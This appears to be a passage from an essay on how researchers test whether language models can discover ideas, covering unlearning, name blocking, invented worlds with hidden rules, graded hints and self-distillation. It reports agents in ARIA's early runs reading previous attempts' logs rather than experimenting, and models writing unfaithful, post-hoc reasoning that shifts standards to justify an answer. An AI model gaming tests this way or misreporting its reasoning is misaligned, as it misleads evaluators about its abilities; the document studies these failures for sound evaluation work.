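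Models trained on old text are also weaker. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. Modern information can also leak in through the modern models that helped teach talkie to hold a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded talkie's answers, and a smaller version of talkie answered in listicles after this training.

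A model trained only on text from before 1931, such as talkie, can't have memorised a Python program, so Python can be used to test whether it can find a solution rather than recall one. Levine and colleagues gave such models a few example programs in the prompt and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. The models succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples, such as swapping a plus for a minus to turn an encoder into a decoder.

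The team estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If such a model failed to find general relativity, that would be little evidence about what today's much stronger models can do. A success would be remarkable, provided that nothing about the theory had leaked into the training text.

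### Forming new hypotheses

Some researchers doubt that even a very capable language model could pass Hassabis's test. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, begins with three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case and predicts the result, as when a computer runs a program. Induction works out a rule from many cases and results, as when a programmer writes a function to satisfy a set of tests. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes an explanation for it. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly getting better at deduction, but are structurally incapable of the abduction that new theories require.

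Zahavy's main example is general relativity. Einstein had few observations to generalise from, because Newton's theory fitted almost all of them extremely well. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. Einstein also couldn't have deduced his axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy argues that he instead used abduction, by imagining physical experiences, and that AI would need a physically consistent model of the world to do the same.

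Zahavy's claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he accepts that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but denies that they can invent a cause that has no template in language. He also concedes that a model could plausibly derive the consequences of general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

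The historical half of this argument seems to me stronger than the conclusion about models requires, but that conclusion does not follow from it.

Einstein may have relied on physical imagination, but there could be other ways to reach the same axioms. A model could propose many candidate axioms, most of them bad, and use deduction to check each one against Mercury's orbit. Calling a model "structurally incapable" of reaching them would mean that its chance of success on a single attempt is exactly zero, which no number of failures can establish.

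Results in mathematics have since cast doubt on the claim. In May 2026, four months after Zahavy's paper, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Zhang quotes Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, who calls this a genuine conceptual advance. He thinks the AI introduced small new abstractions along the way rather than simply searching by brute force, although it still combined ideas from the existing literature.

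The disproof counts against the view that models can only fit patterns and apply rules mechanically. It doesn't settle Zahavy's narrower claim, because mathematicians had already set the axioms, and a finished proof is deduction however inventive the search for it was.

Mullainathan is more doubtful about physics. He and his colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, and it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each one. But as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* explains, the researchers had trained this model to predict orbits. Its failure shows that good predictions don't require the right law, but it is weaker evidence about general models that can reason and ask for experiments.

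### Making a model forget

A tester can try to remove one result from an existing model instead of training a new one. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposed this as a test of discovery but did not carry it out. The tester would remove the result and its "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, supporting lemmas and any chain of reasoning that leads to the result. The model would then have to derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools, and a proof checker or a hidden set of software tests would verify the answer.

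It isn't obvious where the forget-closure should end. A tester who removes the difference-of-squares trick for factoring 8051 must decide whether to remove the rule for multiplying out brackets too, since anyone who knows that rule can derive the trick in one line. Taken literally, the closure of a theorem includes the axioms that entail it, and removing those would leave the model with nothing to derive the theorem from.

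*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* turned the proposal into an experiment on 20 algorithms and three small models. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model for each algorithm, as follows:

1. They wrote a forget set of 40 to 60 questions. Some name the algorithm and ask what it does, and others describe a problem and ask how to solve it. Each answer had to begin with "Okay, I remember it", so that the model could not succeed just by learning to open with a refusal.
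2. They collected a retain set of about 20,000 programming and mathematics examples, with the original model's own answers, to preserve its other abilities.
3. They taught the model to respond as if it had never heard of the algorithm. To get realistic examples, they replaced the algorithm's name with a random string, recorded the original model's answers, and put the real name back.
4. For each question in the forget set, the model wrote 16 answers. Another model judged them, giving a reward of 1 to answers that were readable and disclosed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 to all others.

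The third step is necessary because the training in the fourth compares answers with one another. The score of an answer with reward r is

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers earn the reward, those 4 score about +1.7 each and the others about −0.6, so the model shifts towards answers like the rewarded ones. If all 16 reveal the algorithm, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. The readability condition stops the model from earning rewards with gibberish.

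Throughout, the training minimises a sum of two losses:

total loss = forgetting loss + λ × retention loss

The weight λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much the training protects other abilities.

To measure forgetting, the researchers asked roughly 50 new questions per algorithm and had a model judge whether the answers revealed any knowledge of it. On average, 96%, 94% and 90% of the answers from the three models revealed none. But the judge also counted an answer as forgotten when it contained too little information to tell, and the multiple-choice questions included the option "I am not sure". A model could therefore get a high forgetting rate by giving uninformative answers.

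Yang warns that suppressing knowledge is not the same as removing it. A little further training, or the right prompt, can bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have lost, so Yang recommends trying both and also looking for traces of the result in the model's internal activity.

Dijkstra's algorithm had the lowest forgetting rate in all three models. After unlearning, about a quarter of Gemma-4-12B's answers still revealed it, and the model solved the Dijkstra task without hints in 88% of attempts, up from 52% before. Whatever caused the rise, these successes are poor evidence of reinvention, because the model had not fully forgotten the algorithm.

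### Whether unlearning damages the ability to reinvent

Failures after unlearning are ambiguous too, because the training may damage the model's ability to work out the algorithm as well as remove its memory of it.

Making the models forget an algorithm also did some general damage. Gemma's average score on the AIME mathematics problems fell from 82% to 68%. The copy made to forget the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, a way of restoring text that a compression program has rearranged, scored only 46%. Its weaker reasoning may be part of why it never recovered the algorithm without hints. The two Qwen models lost only three to four points on average.

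The researchers reply that they trained only on questions about concepts, not on the programming tasks used to test recovery. They also point out that hints close much of the gap between the unlearned and original models. This is good evidence that the models can still write the program once they have the idea, but weaker evidence that they can still come up with the idea, which is the ability in question.

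The training on Dijkstra's algorithm raises a concern because it penalised working out the method as well as remembering it. Under the judge's instructions, an answer earned no reward if it correctly stated the core mechanism, even as a fresh derivation, and the forget set included questions such as how to solve the shortest-path problem.

The researchers treat the recovery rate after unlearning as an approximate upper bound on what the model could invent, because some knowledge probably remains. That holds only if the remaining knowledge helps the model more than damage from the unlearning hurts it. A useful control would be to apply the same training to an algorithm that the original model does not know but can work out. The model would have no memory of it to remove, so any fall in its success rate would come from damage.

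### Blocking the algorithm's name

The same researchers also tried a lighter intervention that needs no retraining. They blocked the word fragments that begin algorithm names while the model worked on a problem. When they blocked "Dijkstra", Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote "Dijsktra", and when they blocked that, it wrote "DJikstra". They therefore repeated the process for up to three rounds, blocking 42 fragments in total for this model and algorithm.

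Across four models, blocking names cut the recovery rate by 23.2 percentage points on average. Coverage, the share of algorithms that a model solved at least once, fell only from 98.8% to 92.5%. So the models could usually still find a solution, but less reliably.

The effect was largest for some of the harder algorithms. The Stoer–Wagner algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved this task in about 70% of attempts normally and in none with the names blocked. In one attempt, it found the lowest-weight set of links that cuts off a single point, which is a different, easier problem.

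The names apparently help the models retrieve what they know, much as the letter u helped Qwen2.5-72B produce "unilateralism". Some of the drop may occur because the blocked fragments include ordinary ones such as "War" (from Warshall) and "Success". Blocking the same fragments also lowered the models' scores by 3.7 points on general programming problems and by 6.0 points on the AIME.

Solving a task with the names blocked doesn't show that a model reinvented the solution either, because the model still has the knowledge. Qwen3-4B-Thinking still solved the Dijkstra task in 93% of attempts, in one case by describing the familiar steps without naming them. Blocking a name tests how much a model depends on that one cue.

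### Invented worlds with hidden rules

If the tester makes up the laws of nature, the model cannot have read about them. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes such a test by ARIA, a British agency that funds research. ARIA built five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, and three to six instruments for experiments. An AI system called Albert explores the world, lists hypotheses, chooses one and tests it, repeating this for up to 24 hours before submitting a theory.

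Results varied widely between worlds. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every rule in the world of cause and effect, and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the other three worlds, neither found more than three of the five. The scoring was generous. ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalise wrong rules, so an agent could list every rule it suspected without losing points.

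These worlds come closer to testing Zahavy's claim than mathematics does, because the agent has to propose the rules as well as reason from them. But a rule can be false on Earth and still have a familiar form, such as a known law with one number changed. Finding it might then need only the ordinary kind of abduction that Zahavy already accepts that models can do. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't judge how unfamiliar they are. ARIA also raises the concern that if models help to build the worlds, the rules may be easy for models to guess.

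The answer can also leak from the test itself. In early runs, when old logs or shared folders were visible, agents sometimes tried to read previous attempts instead of discovering the rules through experiments. ARIA then isolated the runs from one another and restricted the agents' memory. Testers who use any of the other remedies need the same precaution, since even a carefully filtered model can read the answer in a leftover file.

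### Unpublished results

The last remedy is to test models on unpublished research. In one early case, an AI system received only introductory information about a problem in microbiology and proposed a hypothesis that matched researchers' unpublished findings. Shadow evaluations extend this to whole projects: an agent works on the research question from an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its work.

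Using unpublished research tests the model on real science rather than an invented world, and doesn't require altering the model as unlearning does. But it depends on researchers who are willing to share work before publication, and once the paper appears, later models may train on it. The model may also still have clues to the result, because researchers tend to build on their own earlier papers. A tester should therefore check how much of the new result someone could have guessed from those papers.

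## Giving the solution in graded hints

Once the answer is out of the model, a tester can give it back a little at a time and see how much the model needs before it succeeds. This is the most direct way to locate a failure. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* uses three levels, which look like this for Dijkstra's algorithm:

- No hint: the model gets the problem and a limit on how many steps the method may take.
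- The central idea: the prompt adds that the model should keep choosing the unvisited point that appears closest to the start, and use it to update the distances to that point's neighbours.
- Every step in words: the prompt adds the whole procedure, from setting the starting distance to zero to marking each point as visited, but no code.

### What success at each level implies

A model that succeeds only when given every step can implement the method but can't work it out. A model that succeeds when given just the central idea can also develop an idea into a method, and its difficulty is finding the idea. If a model fails even when given every step, its failure without hints is little evidence of whether it can discover ideas, because it would probably have failed to write the program even if it had thought of the idea.

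A little arithmetic makes this more precise. Let f be the chance that the model finds the central idea, d the chance that it develops the idea into a full method, and i the chance that it turns the method into a working program. If each hint replaces one stage and changes nothing else, then

success with no hint = f × d × i

success with the central idea = d × i

success with every step = i

Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts with no hint, 40% with the idea and 80% with every step. Then i is 80%, d is 50% (40/80) and f is 25% (10/40), so finding the idea is the weakest stage.

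The chances of success at each stage multiply, so helping the model with one stage may have no visible effect. If a model almost never finds the idea and, even with the idea, writes a correct program only 5% of the time, giving it the idea raises its success rate to 5% at most. A tester who makes ten attempts will probably see no change and may wrongly conclude that the model had no trouble with the idea.

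Hints can also change what the model tries. As a control, the researchers gave the same hints to the original models, before any unlearning. One task was to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, which the Hungarian algorithm does. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved it in 44.5% of attempts with no hint, 10.2% when the hint gave the idea and 1.6% when it gave every step. By the formula, f would be over 400%. The researchers suspect that the model recalls a program it knows when it has no hint, but follows the description when it has one and makes more mistakes.

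In other cases, a hint helps the model recall something it already knows. The original Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a version of the model without the long reasoning, solved the Dijkstra task in 2.3% of attempts unaided and 89.8% when given the central idea. It had almost certainly read about such a famous algorithm, so the hint probably worked as a reminder. The same can happen after unlearning if some of the knowledge remains. A jump in success at the idea level is therefore good evidence that the model lacked access to the idea, but weaker evidence that it can develop an idea that is new to it.

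### Twenty algorithms at three levels

The full experiment covered 20 classic algorithms and three models whose weights anyone can download: the two Qwen models, with 4 billion parameters each, and Gemma-4-12B, with 12 billion. After unlearning, each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each hint level, spread over eight versions of the problem. Each attempt lasted up to 20 rounds, in which the model could run code, submit a program and revise it after a failure.

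To succeed, a program had to give the right output and finish within a time limit on every test case. The researchers set the limit for each algorithm by timing their own program on each case, taking the longest average time and adding a tenth of a second. This rules out correct but slower methods. In the first version of the paper, which covered ten algorithms, Qwen3-4B-Thinking could find a word in a long text correctly without hints, but not fast enough to count as having reinvented the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm.

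Some bad programs also passed the tests, so the researchers read every program that passed. One task was to find the item that makes up more than half of a list, using very little memory. Gemma submitted a program that looked at up to 64 positions in the list and counted how often the item at each one occurred. It passed every test, but the researchers rejected it because it would fail if the list were arranged in a particular way.

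These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with the original model for comparison:

| | No hint | Central idea | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recovery rate, after unlearning | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Average recovery rate, original model | 80.7% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| Coverage, after unlearning | 50% | 65% | 100% |
| Coverage, original model | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler, after unlearning | 0% | 0% | 100% |
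| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler, original model | 76.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Hierholzer, after unlearning | 0% | 0% | 4.7% |
| Hierholzer, original model | 42.2% | 35.2% | 50.0% |

On average, hints made almost no difference to the original model, but they more than doubled the recovery rate after unlearning. So they mainly replaced what unlearning had removed rather than making the tasks easier in general. Most of the improvement came from the steps, which added about 34 percentage points, compared with 9 for the central idea.

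Without hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved ten of the 20 tasks. Together, the other two models solved only one task that it didn't, so nine remained unsolved. Even after 128 failures, the true success rate could still be about 2.3%.

The average doesn't show how much the kinds of failure differ between algorithms. Kadane's algorithm finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum, and the model recovered it unaided in 96.1% of attempts, so there was no gap to explain. The model never found the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, which restores text that a compression program has rearranged, but implemented it every time it was given the steps. The difficulty was therefore almost entirely in finding the solution. Giving the model the central idea didn't help, either because the hint was too vague or because the model could not develop it.

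Hierholzer's algorithm finds a route that uses every link in a network exactly once and ends where it began. Even with a hint that gave every step, the unlearned model succeeded in only 6 of 128 attempts, while the original model succeeded half the time with the same hint. The original model may have filled in gaps in the description from memory, or the unlearning may have damaged the other model's ability to write this kind of program. The researchers trained only one unlearned copy for each model and algorithm, so any such damage would affect all 128 attempts. Testing a second copy would help to show which explanation is right.

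The first version of the paper shows a fourth pattern, in the task of finding a majority item. The standard method, by Boyer and Moore, keeps one candidate and a counter that goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't. Qwen3-4B-Thinking never found this method unaided, but it succeeded in 87.5% of attempts when given the central idea and 100% when given every step, so it lacked little besides the idea.

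Testing the original models also shows which failures aren't caused by forgetting. Strassen's algorithm multiplies large grids of numbers (matrices) in fewer operations than the ordinary method. The original Qwen3-4B-Thinking never solved this task unaided or when given the central idea, but solved it in 38.3% of attempts when given every step. If the unlearned copy also fails unaided, that doesn't show that it can't reinvent what it has forgotten, because the original failed without having forgotten anything.

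### Feedback after a failed attempt

In these experiments, the model also got help after each failed submission. Another copy of the same unlearned model, acting as a verifier, explained what was wrong with the program. The researchers compared this with no verifier and with a stronger model in that role, all without hints:

| Verifier | Average recovery rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 50% |
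| The model itself | 30.1% | 50% |
| A stronger model | 36.6% | 50% |

These averages count the unsolved algorithms as zero. Over the ten algorithms solved in each condition, the model succeeded in about 41%, 60% and 73% of attempts. Better feedback therefore helped the model succeed much more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve, but it did not increase the number of tasks solved.

A second result supports this. With 128 attempts, Qwen3-4B-Thinking reached its full coverage (the algorithms it solved at least once) in the first round, before it received any feedback. Up to 19 further rounds per attempt added no new algorithms. The researchers suggest that an attempt depends heavily on its initial direction, and that later rounds mostly refine that direction. If so, fresh attempts are a better use of computation than longer ones.

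One attempt at the Dijkstra task shows how this works. The model first wrote a program that treated every link as equally long, and then submitted the Bellman–Ford algorithm, an older method that is too slow for this task. The verifier ruled out that approach by explaining why it was too slow. In the fourth round, the model itself came up with the better approach of scanning the unprocessed points for the one with the smallest distance, and its program passed.

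In the other attempt, the model was still submitting Bellman–Ford in round 20, although the verifier had repeatedly pointed out the same problem. In round 10 it had considered the right idea, which was to process points in order of their current distance. It dropped this because it associated the idea with Prim's algorithm, which connects all the points in a network using the smallest total length of links. Under the hint levels, this would count as a failure to find the idea, but the model found it and failed to recognise its value. The unlearning may have contributed, since it penalised the model for describing this mechanism.

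Without feedback, the models' answers also became shorter from round to round and contained fewer new ideas, a decline that the researchers call "thought collapse". In one example, the model had concluded by round 10 that the required speed must be a mistake in the problem, and by round 20 it was resubmitting the same failed program with hardly any reasoning. Even without a verifier, the tests still reported that the program had timed out. An explanation of the failure seems to prolong the search more than the bare result does, though in the failed attempt above the model also ended up attributing its failure to the time limit.

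So checking helps the model complete approaches it already tries, but there is little sign that checking supplies new ones. This is partly a result of the design, because the prompt tells the verifier not to mention the correct solution. A verifier that was free to suggest a different approach might have raised coverage.

The number of attempts also limits the conclusion. A model that finds an algorithm once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of not finding it in 128, so feedback could have made some very rare successes slightly more frequent without changing coverage. The first version of the paper contains slight evidence of this, as the model recovered Prim's algorithm in 2 of 128 attempts (1.6%) with the stronger verifier and never with the other two settings.

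Even training the model on the task did not give it an idea it lacked. In the first version, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking for up to 30 rounds on a single algorithm, rewarding correct programs and giving more reward for faster ones. With the steps for Strassen's algorithm in the prompt, the model went from solving none of the eight versions of the problem to solving five. On the majority task with no hint, it never wrote a correct program, so it had no correct programs to learn from.

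Early direction matters when searching for research ideas as well as algorithms. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turned 200 papers from a leading machine learning conference into a game like Twenty Questions. A model sees the research problem and asks up to 100 yes-or-no questions to work out the paper's main idea. A second model, which has read the paper, answers them. The models made most of their progress in the first 30 questions, and three of the six gained almost nothing after that. For four of the models, Gao and colleagues took the best and worst games on each paper, cut both off at question 30 and had the model replay the rest of each three times. The start from the better game still finished ahead on 73% to 79% of the papers.

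None of these experiments measures verification itself. Software tests decide whether a program works, and the verifier only looks for the reason why a submission already known to have failed did so. A model could follow the steps to a working program without understanding why the method is correct, so graded hints don't replace the balanced test of verification.

### How much a hint gives away

The people who write the hints know the answer and decide how much of it counts as the central idea, so a hint at the same level can reveal much more of one solution than of another. The one-sentence hint for Dijkstra's algorithm contains nearly the whole method. The hint for Strassen's algorithm tells the model to split each matrix into quarters and use fewer than eight multiplications of the smaller blocks. The hard part is finding seven products that can be combined into the right answer, and the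 model gets those only at the last level.

Even the version with no hint reveals part of the solution, because it specifies a method that takes at most about n^(log₂ 7) steps to multiply matrices with n rows. Splitting the matrices in half and multiplying eight pairs of blocks takes about n³ steps, since log₂ 8 is 3. A reader who knows this can tell from the exponent that there must be a way to do it with seven multiplications. The problem statement also reveals that a fast method exists, which the original inventor did not know.

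The steps for Strassen's algorithm cover implementation as well as the mathematics. They include switching to ordinary multiplication for blocks of 32 rows or fewer and running the loops in a specified order, both of which can make the program faster. The time limit is so tight that this advice may determine whether the program passes.

Finer levels reduce the problem somewhat. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on a model that works with images and text, describes five levels of hints. The first directs attention to the core concept or a feature of the image and must not mention any method or formula. The second suggests strategies, the third names a theorem or tool, and later hints get more specific, down to individual steps of reasoning. The developers treat the level at which the model succeeds as the minimum information it needs.

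Another option is to reveal the reference solution, starting from the beginning. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) compares this with written hints for helping a model learn from problems that are too hard for it. The model must complete the solution if it sees only part of it, and verify it if it sees the whole. Nobody has to decide what the central idea is, but depending on the proof, the first quarter may contain the decisive trick or only set up notation.

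*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) applies graded hints to real improvements in AI training. Its tasks come from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. An agent starts from one record-setting program and tries to match the speed of the next, with no hint or with some combination of pseudocode (an outline of the program), a description in ordinary language and a short paper. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

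share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent gets to nine, it scores 50%. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, this gives credit for partial progress. But the agent can score well with no hint by finding a different improvement, so a high score doesn't show that it found the original idea.

Hints can also be measured in bits, the unit of information. Gao and colleagues describe a method by Wen and colleagues in which a model asks multiple-choice questions about a paper's main idea and states how likely it thinks each answer is. A guide who knows the paper then selects an answer, at a cost of

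cost in bits = −log₂(probability the model gave to that answer)

An answer that the model thought had a 50% chance counts as 1 bit of help, and one with a 12.5% chance counts as 3. Less expected answers count as more help, so hints for different problems can be compared. However, Gao and colleagues point out that the result depends on how the model reports probabilities as well as on which ideas it can propose. A model that is confidently wrong will seem to need more help.

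All these hints are also correct, which researchers can rarely count on. A model that is told to use a certain idea doesn't have to decide whether the idea is worth pursuing. Gao and colleagues avoid this by including the idea, unmarked, in a survey of possible approaches. In a control condition, they replace only the phrase that names the idea with a plausible decoy. Many models that never reached the idea without the full survey found it within a few questions when they had the survey, and the weaker models gained most.

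They conclude that models can recognise good ideas they fail to generate. Having the idea among the survey's options does make a large difference, but it is less clear how much judgement the models needed, because they could ask about one option after another until the answerer said yes. A stricter test would make the model choose from the survey without getting any answers.

### Hints for larger models

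Models of 4 to 12 billion parameters are small, and a stronger model might develop an idea with much less help. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, tested 19 models, including much larger ones, on 83 problems from programming contests. Each model had one attempt at writing a program in each of three conditions: from the problem alone, after writing its own explanation of how to solve it, and with an explanation by the person who set or tested the problem. A program counted as correct if it passed the contest's official tests.

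On average, the models solved 23.2% of the problems from the statement alone, 23.1% after writing their own explanation, and 37.7% when given the expert's. Writing out a plan first made no difference, so the improvement must have come from the content of the expert's explanation. GPT-5, the strongest model, went from 67.5% to 83.1%, failing on 27 problems unaided and 14 with the expert's explanation. About half of its unaided failures therefore came from not finding a correct method, and the rest from not turning one into a program that was correct and fast enough.

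Current models still benefit from hints on some problems. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) includes 40 puzzles whose human authors posted hints with them. Without the hints, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10.5 percentage points lower on these puzzles, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 15 points lower, a difference of only about six puzzles. Chance could explain part of this. When the models retried 215 puzzles that never had hints, between 9 and 13 went from right to wrong, and as many went from wrong to right. But the loss was concentrated in puzzles with two or more hints, where it was 23.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 26.3 for Opus 5.5, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

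In research, implementing an idea is often much harder than in a contest. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five machine learning papers, removed the new method from each one's code and asked an agent based on GPT-5 to beat the older methods that remained. In one condition they gave the agent a short description of the paper's central idea, with no code or settings. They reasoned that a large improvement would suggest the agent struggled to choose ideas, while similar results would suggest it struggled to carry them out. The results were still poor, so they concluded that execution limited the agent more than the choice of ideas did.

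One task supports them well. The method was to train a generative model to produce extra experience for an agent that learns by trial and error. The GPT-5 agent described the plan correctly, but its generator never produced any data, and the final score was less than 2% of the published one. On another task, teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones, the agent implemented the idea faithfully and reached 78.5% accuracy. Its best result without the hint was 80.4%, and the older method it was supposed to beat reached 86.8%.

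The agent had trouble with ideas on that task too. In more than 20 runs, the methods it came up with by itself all followed the same basic recipe. It needed both a new idea and better execution, so supplying only the idea may change very little.

A third task fits the conclusion less well. The agent had to improve how a language model splits up text about materials science, and its score rose from at best 49% of the published result without the hint to 83% with it. Garikaparthi and colleagues also ran the hinted condition only once per task, while scores without hints varied enormously between runs. The empty generator clearly shows that the agent can fail at execution when it has the right idea, but one run on each of five tasks isn't enough to establish that execution is the larger obstacle in general.

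## Handing over the full solution: reasoning from it and rebuilding it

After the last hint, the tester can give the model the answer to a problem, its worked solution, or a full description of an innovation. The model then has nothing left to find, but it can still fail to write reasoning that leads to the answer, or to turn the description into something that works.

### Writing reasoning towards a known answer

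Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model on reasoning it had written itself, including reasoning towards answers that it had failed to find. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model answers every question in a training set, writing out its reasoning first.
2. The researchers keep the reasoning that ended in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, they put the right answer in the prompt and ask for reasoning again. They call this rationalisation.
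4. They take the answer back out of the prompt and train the model on all the reasoning they kept, as if it had needed no help.
5. They repeat the process with the improved model until its accuracy stops rising.

Without the third step, progress ends once the model fails every question it has left, because failures give it nothing to learn from.

One example is a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct among five options. The reasoning that follows is that the answer should be where grocery items go before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense.

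The six-billion-parameter model reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions like this one. The same model scored 60% when trained to answer without reasoning, and a model 30 times larger scored 73%. Zelikman and colleagues report that rationalisation made learning faster and often improved final accuracy. So training can close at least part of the gap between explaining an answer and finding one.

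The method's weak point is its filter, which lets reasoning into the training set if it ends in the right answer. That is easy to achieve when the prompt contains the answer. The grape example contains almost no argument for the grocery cart, only a restatement of the question and a claim that the marked option fits best.

### Supplying only the start of a solution

A model may need much less than the full solution to solve a problem. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct the opening of a human-written solution to problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used an opening of random length, shorter than a quarter of the solution.

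During training, the model saw each problem both with and without the opening and earned a reward only for a correct final answer. It never had to imitate the human text. Qu and colleagues found that a model trained directly on the human solutions either memorised them or could no longer write reliably in their style or its own.

With POPE, the model could solve about 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts. On competition mathematics, it succeeded on a single attempt as much as 58% of the time, compared with 48% for the original model. That ten-point gain includes the benefit of all the extra training, so the openings don't account for all of it.

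Qu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model often going back over the early steps in its own words when it is given an opening, and so learning to succeed from positions it could plausibly reach by itself. To test this, they told the model to continue without restating any of the opening. It then solved more problems with the opening but fewer without it. Testing the model only with the opening would have made the new instruction look like an improvement.

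The results suggest that on many of these problems the model's main difficulty was getting started. But 128 failures don't rule out occasional success, and ordinary training with no human solutions eventually produced successes on about 6% of the problems.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model teaches another. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, gave the "student" only the problem and the "teacher" the problem with its worked solution. The student writes an attempt. The teacher writes nothing, but at each point in the student's attempt it supplies its own probabilities for the next word or symbol. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, by minimising

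loss = average over positions of D(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match.

Suppose the problem is to differentiate 3x² + 2x − 5, and the student has written 6x and is about to stop. The teacher has the answer, 6x + 2, in its prompt, so it gives a high probability to a plus sign coming next. The student learns from this at the point of the mistake, even though its attempt failed.

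Zhao and colleagues expected this to work because explaining a given answer should be easier than generating one, as checking one often is. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B's average score on three mathematics competitions had risen from 37.1% to 42.5%. Ordinary training with rewards for correct answers raised it to 37.7% at best. The larger models gained much less over the same 100 steps, with the 4-billion-parameter model improving by 0.2 points and the 8-billion-parameter model by 1.6.

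It would be natural to conclude that the teacher understood the solution and passed on what it had learned. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tested this by giving the teacher the solution to a different problem, clearly labelled as such. They also tried several other texts. For Qwen3-4B, the student's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME was:

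| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| (Before training) | 23.2% |
| The solution to the same problem | 30.8% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 35.8% |
| That algebra solution with an error and a wrong final answer | 36.0% |
| Only the right answer to the problem | 18.7% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% |
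| A worked solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2% |
| Nothing | 1.2% |

Seeing a substantial piece of worked mathematics, which changes how the teacher continues a text, was apparently what helped. The mathematics did not need to solve the problem at hand, or even be correct. Giving the teacher only the right answer made the student worse than it was before training.

Ichihara and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so the differences between the higher-scoring conditions may be luck. But across three model sizes and three competitions, solutions to other problems did about as well as the right ones or better, and they scored highest in eight of the nine comparisons.

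They found another explanation for the gains of the smallest model. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, the teacher runs in a mode meant for long reasoning and the student does not. With the same arrangement, the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved even when the teacher saw only the problem. Some of the rise from 37.1% to 42.5% may therefore come from the teacher's mode.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It replaces the true solution with one of the student's own attempts, chosen because its answer matches the most common one. Averaged over five benchmarks, this beat using the true solution when models answered without long reasoning, and tied with it otherwise.

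So a student model's improvement after this kind of training is poor evidence that it understood the solutions it saw. A tester could check POPE's results the same way, by supplying the opening of a solution to a different problem.

### Plausible reasoning for a wrong answer

A model that knows where it has to end up can write its reasoning backwards from there. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much the answer steers the writing. At each word, they compared how uncertain the model was about what came next with and without the answer in view:

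dependence on the answer = average over words of (uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with it)

If four next words are equally likely when the model isn't given the answer (2 bits of uncertainty) and two are equally likely when it is (1 bit), the answer has removed 1 bit at that point. Reasoning can score high on this measure without mentioning the answer.

Peng and colleagues found that telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end made its reasoning share fewer words with the answer but depend on it more. They suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Models trained on such reasoning also did worse. It worked better to have the model first outline abstract steps without any values, such as "calculate the ratio", and then fill them in. Training on reasoning from a refined version of this method improved results by up to 10 points over the instruction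 to hide the answer.

Models sometimes do the same when nobody has given them an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to a question and its reverse, and justify it by changing their standards. When comparing two places, for instance, a model may use one geographical standard for the first question and another for the second. In other cases, it states a fact correctly in one answer and incorrectly in the other.

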